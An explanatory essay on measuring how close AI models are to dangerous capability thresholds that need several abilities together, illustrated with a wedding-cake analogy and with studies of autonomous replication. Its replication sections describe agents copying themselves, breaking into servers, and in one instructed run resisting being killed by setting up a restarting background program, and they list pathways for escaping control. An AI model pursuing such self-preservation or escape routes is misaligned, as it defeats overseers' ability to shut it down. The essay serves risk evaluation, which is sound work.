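# Judging how close an AI model is to a dangerous capability threshold that requires several abilities at once

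## What a capability threshold is and why several required abilities make distance hard to judge

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. These might be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model), filters that block dangerous requests, or a halt to further development. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023. Most concern abilities that could lead to deaths or damage on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking critical computer systems, or automating AI research.

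Some of these abilities are themselves made up of several abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper describes one such combination, autonomous replication, as the ability of models to copy themselves across servers, manage their own deployment and earn revenue to keep running. A model that could copy itself onto new servers but not earn the money to rent them would fall short, as would one that could earn money but not copy itself. Judging which of the two is nearer to the threshold, and by how much, requires a rule for combining partial abilities, and more than one rule is defensible.

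### What thresholds are for

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives, compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can measure and forecast compute early, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given level of harm. US aviation rules, for example, cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are more principled, but nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably enough to depend on them.

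Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk and more closely tied to it than compute is. The tie is imperfect because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

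The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that by early 2025 capability thresholds had become the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

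Capability thresholds are attractive because they allow "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches the stated level, the developer applies the stated protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that this form suits dangers that have not yet appeared, since it avoids both spending on safeguards too early and applying them too late.

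### Words rather than scores

Nearly all of these thresholds are stated in words. Amazon's threshold for weapons, for example, covers a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. It gives no figure for "reliably", so a tester has to choose one to apply the threshold.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, so that evaluators can compare models. The result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks (or of repeated attempts at one task) that the model completes correctly. Many recent tests involve agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run in a loop, so that they act, receive the result and act again. An agent's score therefore reflects the tools as well as the model.

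Uplift is what people achieve with a model's help minus what comparable people achieve without it, so its size depends on the baseline. METR's excerpts show that Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools, while OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical assistance uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A model could show a large uplift over the 2021 baseline but only a modest one over existing tools.

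One reason not to write the success rate or the uplift into the threshold itself is the lack of a track record. Nuclear engineers can often base their risk figures on how frequently components have failed. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum notes, estimates remain largely qualitative, and where numbers exist they often come from consulting experts. Microsoft's reason is flexibility, since a threshold in words can apply to different models and settings while assessment methods are still immature. A threshold written as a benchmark score would also have to change if the benchmark became too easy, which can happen within a year, while a description of what the model enables people to do can stay the same.

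Capability thresholds can be vague. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and quoted the company's admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities.

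A developer can reconcile the two demands by defining the threshold in words first and then choosing a score to represent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this method. The developer defines the level of ability at which misuse could occur, then maps that level to a specific score on a suite of tests. The score is a stand-in for the defined level, and much of the judgement goes into choosing it.

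METR names Magic and xAI as the two developers whose policies emphasise quantitative benchmarks. One of xAI's limits requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, though this measures whether the model refuses rather than what it can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for thresholds that all laboratories would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text.

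Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that the proposal's perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make from reasoning step by step, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). When a threshold requires several abilities, a single number for general ability also cannot show which of them a model lacks, so the "other evaluations" would have to identify the missing ones.

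### Why developers need the distance in advance

Developers need warning before a model crosses a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* added an "alert threshold" to those tests, a score that indicates the critical level may be near. Shah and colleagues add that developers can schedule their work on mitigations using a forecast of when a model will reach the threshold.

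Discovering late that a model has reached a threshold can interrupt development and leave too little time to add protections. For its highest level, Critical, OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains. Some protections also take more than a single company can do quickly. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a finding by the research institute RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that expects to need such security has to start working on it, or at least asking for help, years ahead.

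Testing for a threshold is also difficult, because quick tests, such as sets of questions, stop being informative once models pass them. Anthropic reported that its models had passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory (where people handle real biological materials), but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

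An estimate of how close a model is to a threshold helps a developer decide when a slow and costly test is worth running. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations for this reason. If the estimate puts the model too close to the threshold, the developer pays for tests and safeguards it does not yet need, and if it puts the model too far away, testing may not begin until the model has already crossed.

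### The vocabulary, with a wedding cake

Suppose Maria has promised to supply a wedding cake. She must bake the layers, ice them and drive the finished cake to the venue intact. Each ability that the outcome requires is a component. A component's required level is how well she must perform it for the plan to work. Suppose that level is nine successes in ten for each of the three components.

Maria already bakes and drives at that level, but her icing comes out right only five times in ten. Her shortfall on each ability is the gap between her measured level and the required level, which is 40 percentage points for icing and zero for baking and driving. Icing is the binding component, the one whose shortfall currently blocks her.

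A pathway is a set of components that together suffice for the outcome, and there may be several. Maria could buy plain layers from a bakery, and then icing and driving would be enough. That would not help her much, because both pathways require icing.

The cake is an example of a conjunctive threshold, which a person or a model crosses only by having all the components of at least one pathway at the same time. Her excellent sponge does not compensate for icing that slides off it. Google DeepMind uses the same idea in its definition of a critical level, which METR quotes as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. If the set is minimal, a model that lacks any member of it cannot take that path. Some thresholds have more than one pathway. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by satisfying either of two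 descriptions.

Distance is the combined shortfall from the threshold, in a stated unit. With one component, the evaluator only has to subtract the model's score from the required score, but with several, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the shortfalls. One component may be measured by success rate and another by uplift, and the two can't be added without a conversion. The evaluator also has to decide whether a surplus on one component makes up for a deficit on another. In addition, the easiest pathway to the threshold for one model may be unavailable to another.

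Separate scores may also mislead. Maria may have practised her icing on cool cakes during free afternoons, but on the night before the wedding she will have to ice a cake she has just baked, late and in a hurry. Only an end-to-end test, in which she or the model has to complete the whole chain, shows whether the separate abilities work in combination.

### Three meanings of "close"

People say that a model is "close" to a threshold without saying in what sense. For example, OpenAI once described early versions of models like deep research, its tool for searching and summarising sources, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. That could mean that the models lacked only one or two of the necessary abilities, that they fell slightly short on many, or that OpenAI expected its next models to cross the threshold soon, however large the current gap was.

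These meanings can lead to different judgments of distance. The two invented models below face a threshold with one pathway of five components, and we assume each unfinished component improves at a steady pace.

| Model | Components below the required level | Shortfall on each of these | Improvement on each, per year | Time until crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 80 points | 6 months |
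| B | 5 of 5 | 5 points | 5 points | 12 months |

A is closer than B when judged by the number of missing components, but B is closer when judged by the size of the shortfalls, whether we compare the largest gap or the total (40 points for A against 25 for B). A would also cross the threshold sooner, because its one weak component is improving so fast. If that component gained only 10 points a year, A would need four years to cross and B would get there first, even though every current score would be the same.

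Each meaning of distance suits a different purpose. An evaluator can count the missing components to see what to keep testing. The size of the shortfalls describes the model as it is today. Someone planning safeguards needs the crossing date, which is when a component, or the whole threshold, reaches its required level. Scores from a single day are not enough to determine that date.

### Three rules for combining shortfalls

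Even when evaluators consider only a model's present abilities, they can turn the same list of component scores into a distance in three ways. The averaging rule uses the mean score, or the share of components the model passes, to measure how much of the required ability the model has overall. The weakest-link rule uses only the component with the largest shortfall, to identify what is holding the model back most. The pathway rule estimates the model's chance of completing each available pathway in full, and uses these estimates to judge how likely the model is to bring about the dangerous outcome by any of them.

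The averaging rule makes Maria look better than she is, since two of her three components are already good enough. Under the weakest-link rule, she still needs to practise her icing. A couple deciding whether to order from her would want the answer to the third question, which is how likely a whole cake is to arrive.

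## Writing the threshold as required abilities and alternative pathways

A phrase such as "autonomous replication" doesn't specify which abilities a model needs. An evaluator has to decide this before measuring anything, because the model's distance from the threshold depends on the list of abilities as well as on its scores. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, observe that most threats need several capabilities, or at least offer more than one path to harm. A written threshold should therefore show which abilities are required together and which are alternatives.

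### The procedure

1. State the outcome, including who brings it about and with what help.
2. List the stages that lead to it.
3. Ask of each stage whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, cross the stage out.
4. Ask of each remaining stage what could replace it, such as another method, a tool or a human helper.
5. Join the stages that the outcome needs with AND, and the alternatives within a stage with OR.

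Maria's outcome is an iced wedding cake that arrives at the venue intact. Suppose her first list of stages is baking the layers, icing them, making sugar flowers and driving to the venue. The cake can arrive without flowers, so she crosses them out. (If the couple ordered flowers, she stated the outcome wrongly and has to go back to step 1.) As before, she could buy plain layers, and she could also hire a courier instead of driving, but nobody else can do the icing. Her threshold is then:

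(bake OR buy layers) AND ice AND (drive OR hire a courier)

With two ways to get the layers, one way to ice them and two ways to deliver the cake, there are 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 pathways:

- bake, ice, drive
- bake, ice, hire a courier
- buy layers, ice, drive
- buy layers, ice, hire a courier

Each of these is a minimal pathway, which means that all of its components are needed for it to produce the outcome. Baking, icing, driving and making sugar flowers would also produce a delivered cake, but that set is not minimal because the flowers are unnecessary. If Maria is very bad at making sugar flowers, including them would make her look further from delivering a cake than she is.

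The list of minimal pathways also shows which weaknesses matter. Icing is in all four, while baking is in only two, so Maria could be a terrible baker and still succeed.

Switching pathways can change the level required of the remaining components. For example, if the courier takes corners faster than Maria does, the icing has to be firmer. The evaluator should therefore record required levels separately for each pathway.

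Evaluators also have to decide how finely to divide the stages. Gekker and colleagues point out that finding security weaknesses in software could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of weakness. A workable rule is to split a stage when its parts have different substitutes. Maria has no reason to separate baking the layers from cooling them, because buying layers replaces both steps.

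### When a person supplies some of the abilities

Many thresholds concern a model that helps a person cause harm. The model then has to supply only what the person lacks, so the list of components depends on who the person is.

Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which software developers with no security training use a model to attack critical infrastructure. They narrow it to insiders, developers who already work at the site. This removes programming and basic knowledge of the infrastructure from the list of critical abilities, because the attackers already have them. It also removes researching the target from outside. The ability to move from one machine to another inside the network while still running malicious code remains critical. For an outsider, researching the target would be critical again. A model that is good at moving through networks but poor at researching targets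 could therefore be close to the threshold for insiders but further from it for outsiders.

The same problem arises in the biorisk chain, which divides a deliberate biological attack into six stages. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) rates the barriers at each stage and the chance of getting through it.

| Stage | What happens | Barriers (time, cost, knowledge, resources, safeguards) | Chance of success |
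|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Someone forms the intent to cause harm | All low | High |
| Idea | They choose a method and make a plan | All low | High |
| Sequence | They obtain biological data | Low, except medium for safeguards | High |
| Biosystem | They create the physical pathogen | All high | Low |
| Testing | They evaluate whether it causes harm | All high | Low |
| Dispersal | They release it | Low for time, medium for resources, high for the rest | Medium |

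The paper calls these ratings notional, so they illustrate a method and are not measurements. If they are roughly right, a model that helps only with the first three stages changes little, since an attacker would probably get through those anyway. The paper therefore suggests that AI's effect on the last three stages may be more important to analyse.

An evaluator should not automatically turn the six stages into six components. In a misuse threshold, the attacker brings the intent, so insight is not an ability the model needs. According to the paper, some scenarios also do not include every stage. Whether testing belongs on the list depends on how the outcome is worded. If the outcome is an attempted attack, testing is not strictly necessary. If the threshold includes the word "reliably", as Amazon's does, the case for keeping testing is much stronger. The choice matters because testing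 is one of the two stages with the lowest chance of success.

The paper assumes that the chain has the same stages with and without AI, based on a 2024 judgment that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a stage or make a later one unnecessary. Evaluators would need to check that judgment again for newer models, since a tool that made a stage unnecessary would change the pathway as well as the scores along it.

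### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication has more alternatives than the biorisk chain. METR's definition of 2023 is a good place to start. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money
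- use money or other resources to obtain more computing power
- install itself on new systems and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

All four are required, but there is more than one way to meet them. For example, the money could come from freelance work or cybercrime, and "other resources" could replace it.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) concerns the wider danger of agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In a passage quoted by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, METR argues that misaligned agents can do only limited damage as long as people can easily catch them and shut them down. Replication gives the agents ways to avoid that. On this account, the dangerous outcome is better described as copies of the model continuing to run,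 without human help, on computers that its developer does not control, rather than as a copy running for an hour before someone switches it off.

The stages are then obtaining the weights, obtaining money, obtaining computing power ("compute"), copying the model onto that compute, and persisting there. We can ask the questions in steps 3 and 4 about each stage.

A copy of the model cannot run without the model's weights, but the model does not have to steal them if they are already public or leaked. Kinniment and colleagues left weight theft out of their definition so that the threshold would still be useful after a leak. For a model whose weights are secret, getting them out of the developer's systems is an additional required ability.

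A model needs money only on pathways where it pays for its compute. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into servers instead.

A model must have compute, but it can get it in more than one way, such as renting a server or breaking into one. Renting may involve an identity check, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as an example of a key step that models cannot reliably complete. To break in, the model must find a server that is both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it.

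The outcome requires both copying and persisting. Copying includes starting the new model and the software that lets it act, since stored files do nothing until they are run.

A model may need METR's fourth ability, changing strategy after a failure, at any stage, so it is simplest to include it in the required levels instead of treating it as a separate stage. To meet those levels, the model has to get past obstacles it has not met before, not just follow a rehearsed route.

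Written out, the threshold is:

(weights already available OR copy them out) AND ((get money AND pass identity checks AND rent servers) OR (find suitable servers AND break in)) AND copy and start the model AND persist

This gives four minimal pathways.

| Weights | Compute | Components the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public or leaked | Rented | Money, identity checks, renting, copying, persisting |
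| Public or leaked | Broken into | Finding servers, breaking in, copying, persisting |
| Secret | Rented | Copying weights out, money, identity checks, renting, copying, persisting |
| Secret | Broken into | Copying weights out, finding servers, breaking in, copying, persisting |

A model that fails identity checks can't use the two pathways that require rented compute, but it can still use the other two. An evaluator who had listed only the rental pathways would have concluded that identity checks were keeping the model below the threshold, when it might have been able to reach the threshold by another pathway.

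A human helper could also supply a server or an account. The words "without human help" exclude that here, but a threshold for people deliberately releasing self-copying agents would have to include it. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate threat from an agent acting on its own initiative, and note that such an agent faces additional barriers, such as obtaining its own weights.

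### How the definition moves the distance

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to a command line, told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device", and gave it no help during the trial. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions as the original was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

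These agents had to work out how to replicate themselves by exploring the folder that contained their own files, making plans and dealing with errors, sometimes over more than 30 steps. Llama failed to work out how to do this in three of its trials. In some of the failures, it did not account for a working copy needing its own running model, or it started a dummy server in place of one.

However, the agent started in a folder that contained its own weights and code, on a machine with enough capacity for two copies. It therefore didn't need to obtain weights, money or compute. The paper acknowledges that other threat models require an AI to earn revenue and buy or rent hardware, and leaves those to future work.

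The 2025 follow-up tested 32 models, with ten trials each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best success rate was 70%. The new copy now had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer, though on the same physical server. To get access, the agent had to pass an authentication check. The study labels this milestone "resource acquisition", but the prompt included the necessary credentials. Using supplied credentials is a much smaller ability than earning money and renting a server despite identity checks.

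Neither study's main test included persistence, which the researchers demonstrated separately and with help. In the 2024 study, they describe a bad actor adding code that catches the shutdown signal and tells the agent to replicate before it stops. In a single run in the follow-up, they instructed an agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it. Restarting is useful to an agent whose process has been killed, but it would not help if the operator switched off the machine.

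Pan and colleagues defend the narrower definition. They treat obtaining resources and replicating as separate abilities, and argue that users may give agents access to other devices for convenience, or that agents may find passwords in files. They also quote a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, under which no AI should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". If that is the red line, the ability to copy itself is enough for a model to cross it, and the studies are good evidence that several models could do so in a simple setting. But the trials left two of METR's four requirements, making money and obtaining compute with it, almost entirely untested, so they are not evidence that the models were near METR's threshold.

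The Fudan definition is not unusual. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also defines self-replication as copying weights, code and the software needed to run them onto other machines without supervision, and does not mention paying for those machines. OpenAI's old Critical level for autonomy went in another direction. As the Fudan follow-up quotes it, a model would meet it by surviving profitably and replicating in the wild, OR by copying itself out under prevailing security, OR by conducting AI research fully autonomously. Escape was therefore sufficient by itself for OpenAI's threshold, while METR's did not require it at all. (OpenAI has since moved replication to a research category that does not hold up releases, according to Air and colleagues.)

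Air and colleagues required their agents to break into a server before installing a working copy of a model on it. Server access was one of the components that the Fudan studies had supplied. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, excluding those in which it refused. In a separate demonstration, it copied itself from one machine to the next across three continents, reaching four machines in under three hours from a single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more often, in 29 of 36 runs, but it was installing Qwen's weights because an outside tester has no access to Claude's. For Claude, the test therefore covered breaking in and installing a model, but not obtaining its own weights.

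| Component | Fudan, 2024 | Fudan, 2025 | Air and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied on the starting machine |
| Money | Left out | Left out | Not needed |
| Compute | Supplied | Credentials supplied | Agent broke into a server whose address it was given |
| Copying and starting | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Persisting | Separate demonstration | Separate demonstration | Not tested against defenders |

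Even copying, the component that all three studies tested, can vary in difficulty. In the follow-up, the agent's folder already contained scripts for starting the model, although the researchers left some necessary packages off the list to see whether the agent would notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, found that leading models in late 2025 struggled more with copying themselves onto compute than with obtaining it. The term "copying" is evidently too imprecise unless the evaluator also states the conditions.

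### Three errors in the list, and how to find them

If the list lacks a component that the outcome requires, the model looks closer to the threshold than it is. Typically, the model passes everything on the list but fails an end-to-end test at a step nobody wrote down. Evaluators can often find the omission earlier by noting everything the researchers supplied. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, this included the target's address, a server with suitable chips, and a web application with one easy weakness and no defensive layers. Air and colleagues suggest that finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. "Find suitable servers" therefore belongs on the list, even though no agent in the study had to do it.

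Supplying a component can be a sensible way to test the others. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often failed to create accounts with web services, so for most tasks they provided the accounts to see how the agents handled the later steps. Otherwise, that one obstacle could have determined the results of many tasks. A judgment of how close the agents are to the threshold should still take their failures at account creation into account.

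An unnecessary component makes a model look further from the threshold than it is. Evaluators can detect one when a model achieves the outcome despite failing the component. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, including logging in to the target server with stolen credentials and, immediately after that, gaining full control of it. On their second target, 90 of 114 runs (79%) logged in, but 107 (94%) gained full control. The weakness in that target let the agent run commands directly, so at least 17 runs gained full control without logging in. An evaluator who treated login as essential would have put the chance of gaining control at no more than 79%.

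On the first target, 31 runs logged in and 30 gained control, so nothing suggested that login was unnecessary. A component can be necessary in one environment and unnecessary in another, so it is worth testing it in more than one before making it a requirement.

An overlooked pathway also makes the model look farther from the threshold than it is, but this error is harder to notice. If the tests cover only the components on the list, the results can't reveal a method that the list omits. Evaluators see a low score on the binding component and have no reason to look for another pathway.

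Looser tests are more likely to reveal the omission, especially those that give the agent an outcome and let it choose the method. In most of the successful runs in the 2026 study, agents copied the weights from the machine where they started. In some, without anyone suggesting it, the agent realised that the same weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. The researchers found this out because they recorded what the agents did as well as whether they succeeded.

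Evaluators can also look for missing pathways without running a model. They can assume that the model will never acquire the binding component and ask specialists how they would reach the outcome without it. If the specialists find a way, evaluators add it to the list as an alternative, joined by OR.

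## Measuring how far each ability falls short

Once evaluators have a list of components, they need a measurement for each. Many scores are published, but few can be used directly to calculate distance from the threshold. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* compares recent models on ten tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 53 points on an index of general intelligence, 73.5% on a test of operating a computer and 3.9% on a test of factual errors, where lower is better. The average of these three numbers, 43.5, is meaningless because it mixes index points with percentages and combines scores where higher is better with one where lower is better.

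### A shared unit and a required level

Even two percentages may not be comparable, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions were. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly. The same model would have scored below 40% if the test had repeated its hardest questions 500 times.

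Zhou and colleagues instead rate the difficulty of each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural sciences. They define a model's ability on a scale as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Llama scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, and repeating the hardest questions in the test would not change that score.

To measure a shortfall, we need a required level as well as a shared unit. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a high jumper in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. Knowing only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts doesn't let us predict her next jump, because we don't know how high the bars were. But we can predict that she will fail if we know that she can clear two metres and the next bar is at three.

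The same reasoning applies to several abilities at once. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

An evaluator can know how important an ability is without knowing what level it has to reach. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the abilities that their work activities needed most, and used the answers to score how well AI systems suited each activity. As they acknowledge, this method does not test whether a system meets a required level.

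The same level on two scales may not represent the same degree of ability. Prunty and colleagues rate memory and social reasoning from 0 to 5, but do not assume that level 4 on one is equivalent to level 4 on the other. A one-level shortfall could therefore be small for memory and large for social reasoning.

A few tests have a required level built in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) scores model-written laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale. A score below 5 means the instructions are missing something essential and would not work, so going from 4 to 6 matters far more than going from 7 to 9. AISI checked the scoring by having people try some of the instructions in a real laboratory. Most benchmarks don't specify a required level, so the evaluator has to work it out from what the pathway needs.

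### Four ways to measure the same icing

Suppose a professional takes two hours to ice the wedding cake and gets it right nine times in ten. An evaluator could describe Maria's icing in four units.

| Unit | Maria now | What the wedding requires |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on this kind of cake | 5 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Score relative to a professional | 56% of the professional's success rate | 100% |
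| Length of icing job she completes half the time | 2 hours | Much more than 2 hours |
| Human help still needed | A friend rescues 5 cakes in 10 | At most 1 in 10 |

The success rate is the most direct of these measures if the test is as hard as the real task. Its main weakness is that very different models can have the same rate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overall rate near 50% is therefore a poor guide to the agent's chance of success on any particular task. If a pathway depends on one specific task, the evaluator should test that task repeatedly instead of averaging over similar ones.

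The format of a test also affects the rate. Multiple-choice questions raise it, because a model that guesses among four options will get 25% right. Bundling several questions into one item lowers it. If a model does each sum correctly 95% of the time and the test marks ten sums as a single item, the model passes about 60% of the items (0.95¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes a test harder without requiring any more mathematical ability.

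### Scores relative to experts

AISI's troubleshooting tests compare models with human experts on questions that ask for advice about common problems in laboratory experiments. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which means a score of a little over 80% when the baseline is 44%. Every leading model AISI was testing by late 2025 beat the experts.

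If a pathway requires advice as good as an expert's, the shortfall on this component is zero. But the required level could be lower, since a novice might need only basic advice, or higher, if the pathway involves a problem that experts usually can't solve. An expert baseline measures only how experts perform on the test, so the evaluator still has to work out what level the pathway requires.

The size of a model's lead also depends on how well the experts did. In three further AISI tests, which included photographs from the laboratory, the expert baselines were 42%, 48% and 64%. A perfect score would be 138% above the lowest baseline but only 56% above the highest. A smaller lead can therefore mean that the experts found the test easier.

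### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, which is often several times longer than the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure and tried it on 170 tasks in software and research.

METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. With the average slope on its software tasks, each doubling in length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. An evaluator can use the curve to convert a horizon into a success rate, as long as the required task resembles the tasks METR used.

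A 50% horizon can make a model seem closer to the threshold than it is. Maria's 50% horizon is two hours and the cake takes two hours, but she still spoils half her cakes. On the same curve, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 100 hours to complete an eight-hour task 90% of the time. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tests could not have confirmed a 100-hour horizon.

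A two-hour horizon on METR's tasks may correspond to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are self-contained, and METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish sooner.

The unit also doesn't work when longer tasks are no harder. On one test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because the length of a video is a poor predictor of how hard the questions are.

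### How far apart components can be

The advantage of time horizons is that evaluators can compare quite different abilities in the same unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this with nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. When they had to operate websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If we take 100 minutes as typical of the stronger domains, that is between one minute and two and a half. (The horizons were also growing at different speeds, which matters for forecasting.)

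A model could plan a task well and still fail for a mundane reason, such as clicking in the wrong place. METR cites the OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of operating a desktop computer and found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined.

METR used the best result in each domain, so the figures do not all come from a single model. The model with the best software result can't have beaten the best computer-use result, so the gap between its own two results should be at least as large. This assumes that it appeared on both leaderboards, and METR notes that some leaderboards omitted the best models. The gap sizes are also rough because, where only an overall benchmark score was available, METR had to assume that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own software tasks.

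Computer use has improved since then. According to Anthropic's figures in Journal du Net, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.8% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test. That score doesn't show how much of the gap in horizons has closed, because the test has changed and the score is a percentage rather than a horizon.

More recent evidence of uneven abilities concerns judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. If a threshold for automating AI research requires both programming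 and choosing what to investigate, a model's programming score could be a very poor guide to how close it is to that threshold.

Scores from separate domains are weaker evidence that a model's abilities are uneven when the tasks have no common measure of difficulty. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long professional tasks in 11 domains, and the best model completed 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law. The models may be worse at law than at chip design, or the law tasks may have been harder.

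### Human help, and converting to one unit

The remaining unit is how much human help a model still needs. It is most useful when a model never succeeds alone, because a success rate of zero doesn't distinguish a model that needs one hint from one that needs someone to do most of the work. AISI does something similar by setting a biological design test at two levels of difficulty. In the easier version, the model receives the references it has to look up, and in the harder version, it has to work out what to look for.

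However, counting interventions treats them all as equal. If one friend tells Maria that her icing is too runny and another ices the top tier for her, each counts as one intervention. The count also depends on who is helping, since an expert can get a model unstuck with a remark that a novice wouldn't think of. Help counts as a shortfall only if the threshold's scenario does not allow for it.

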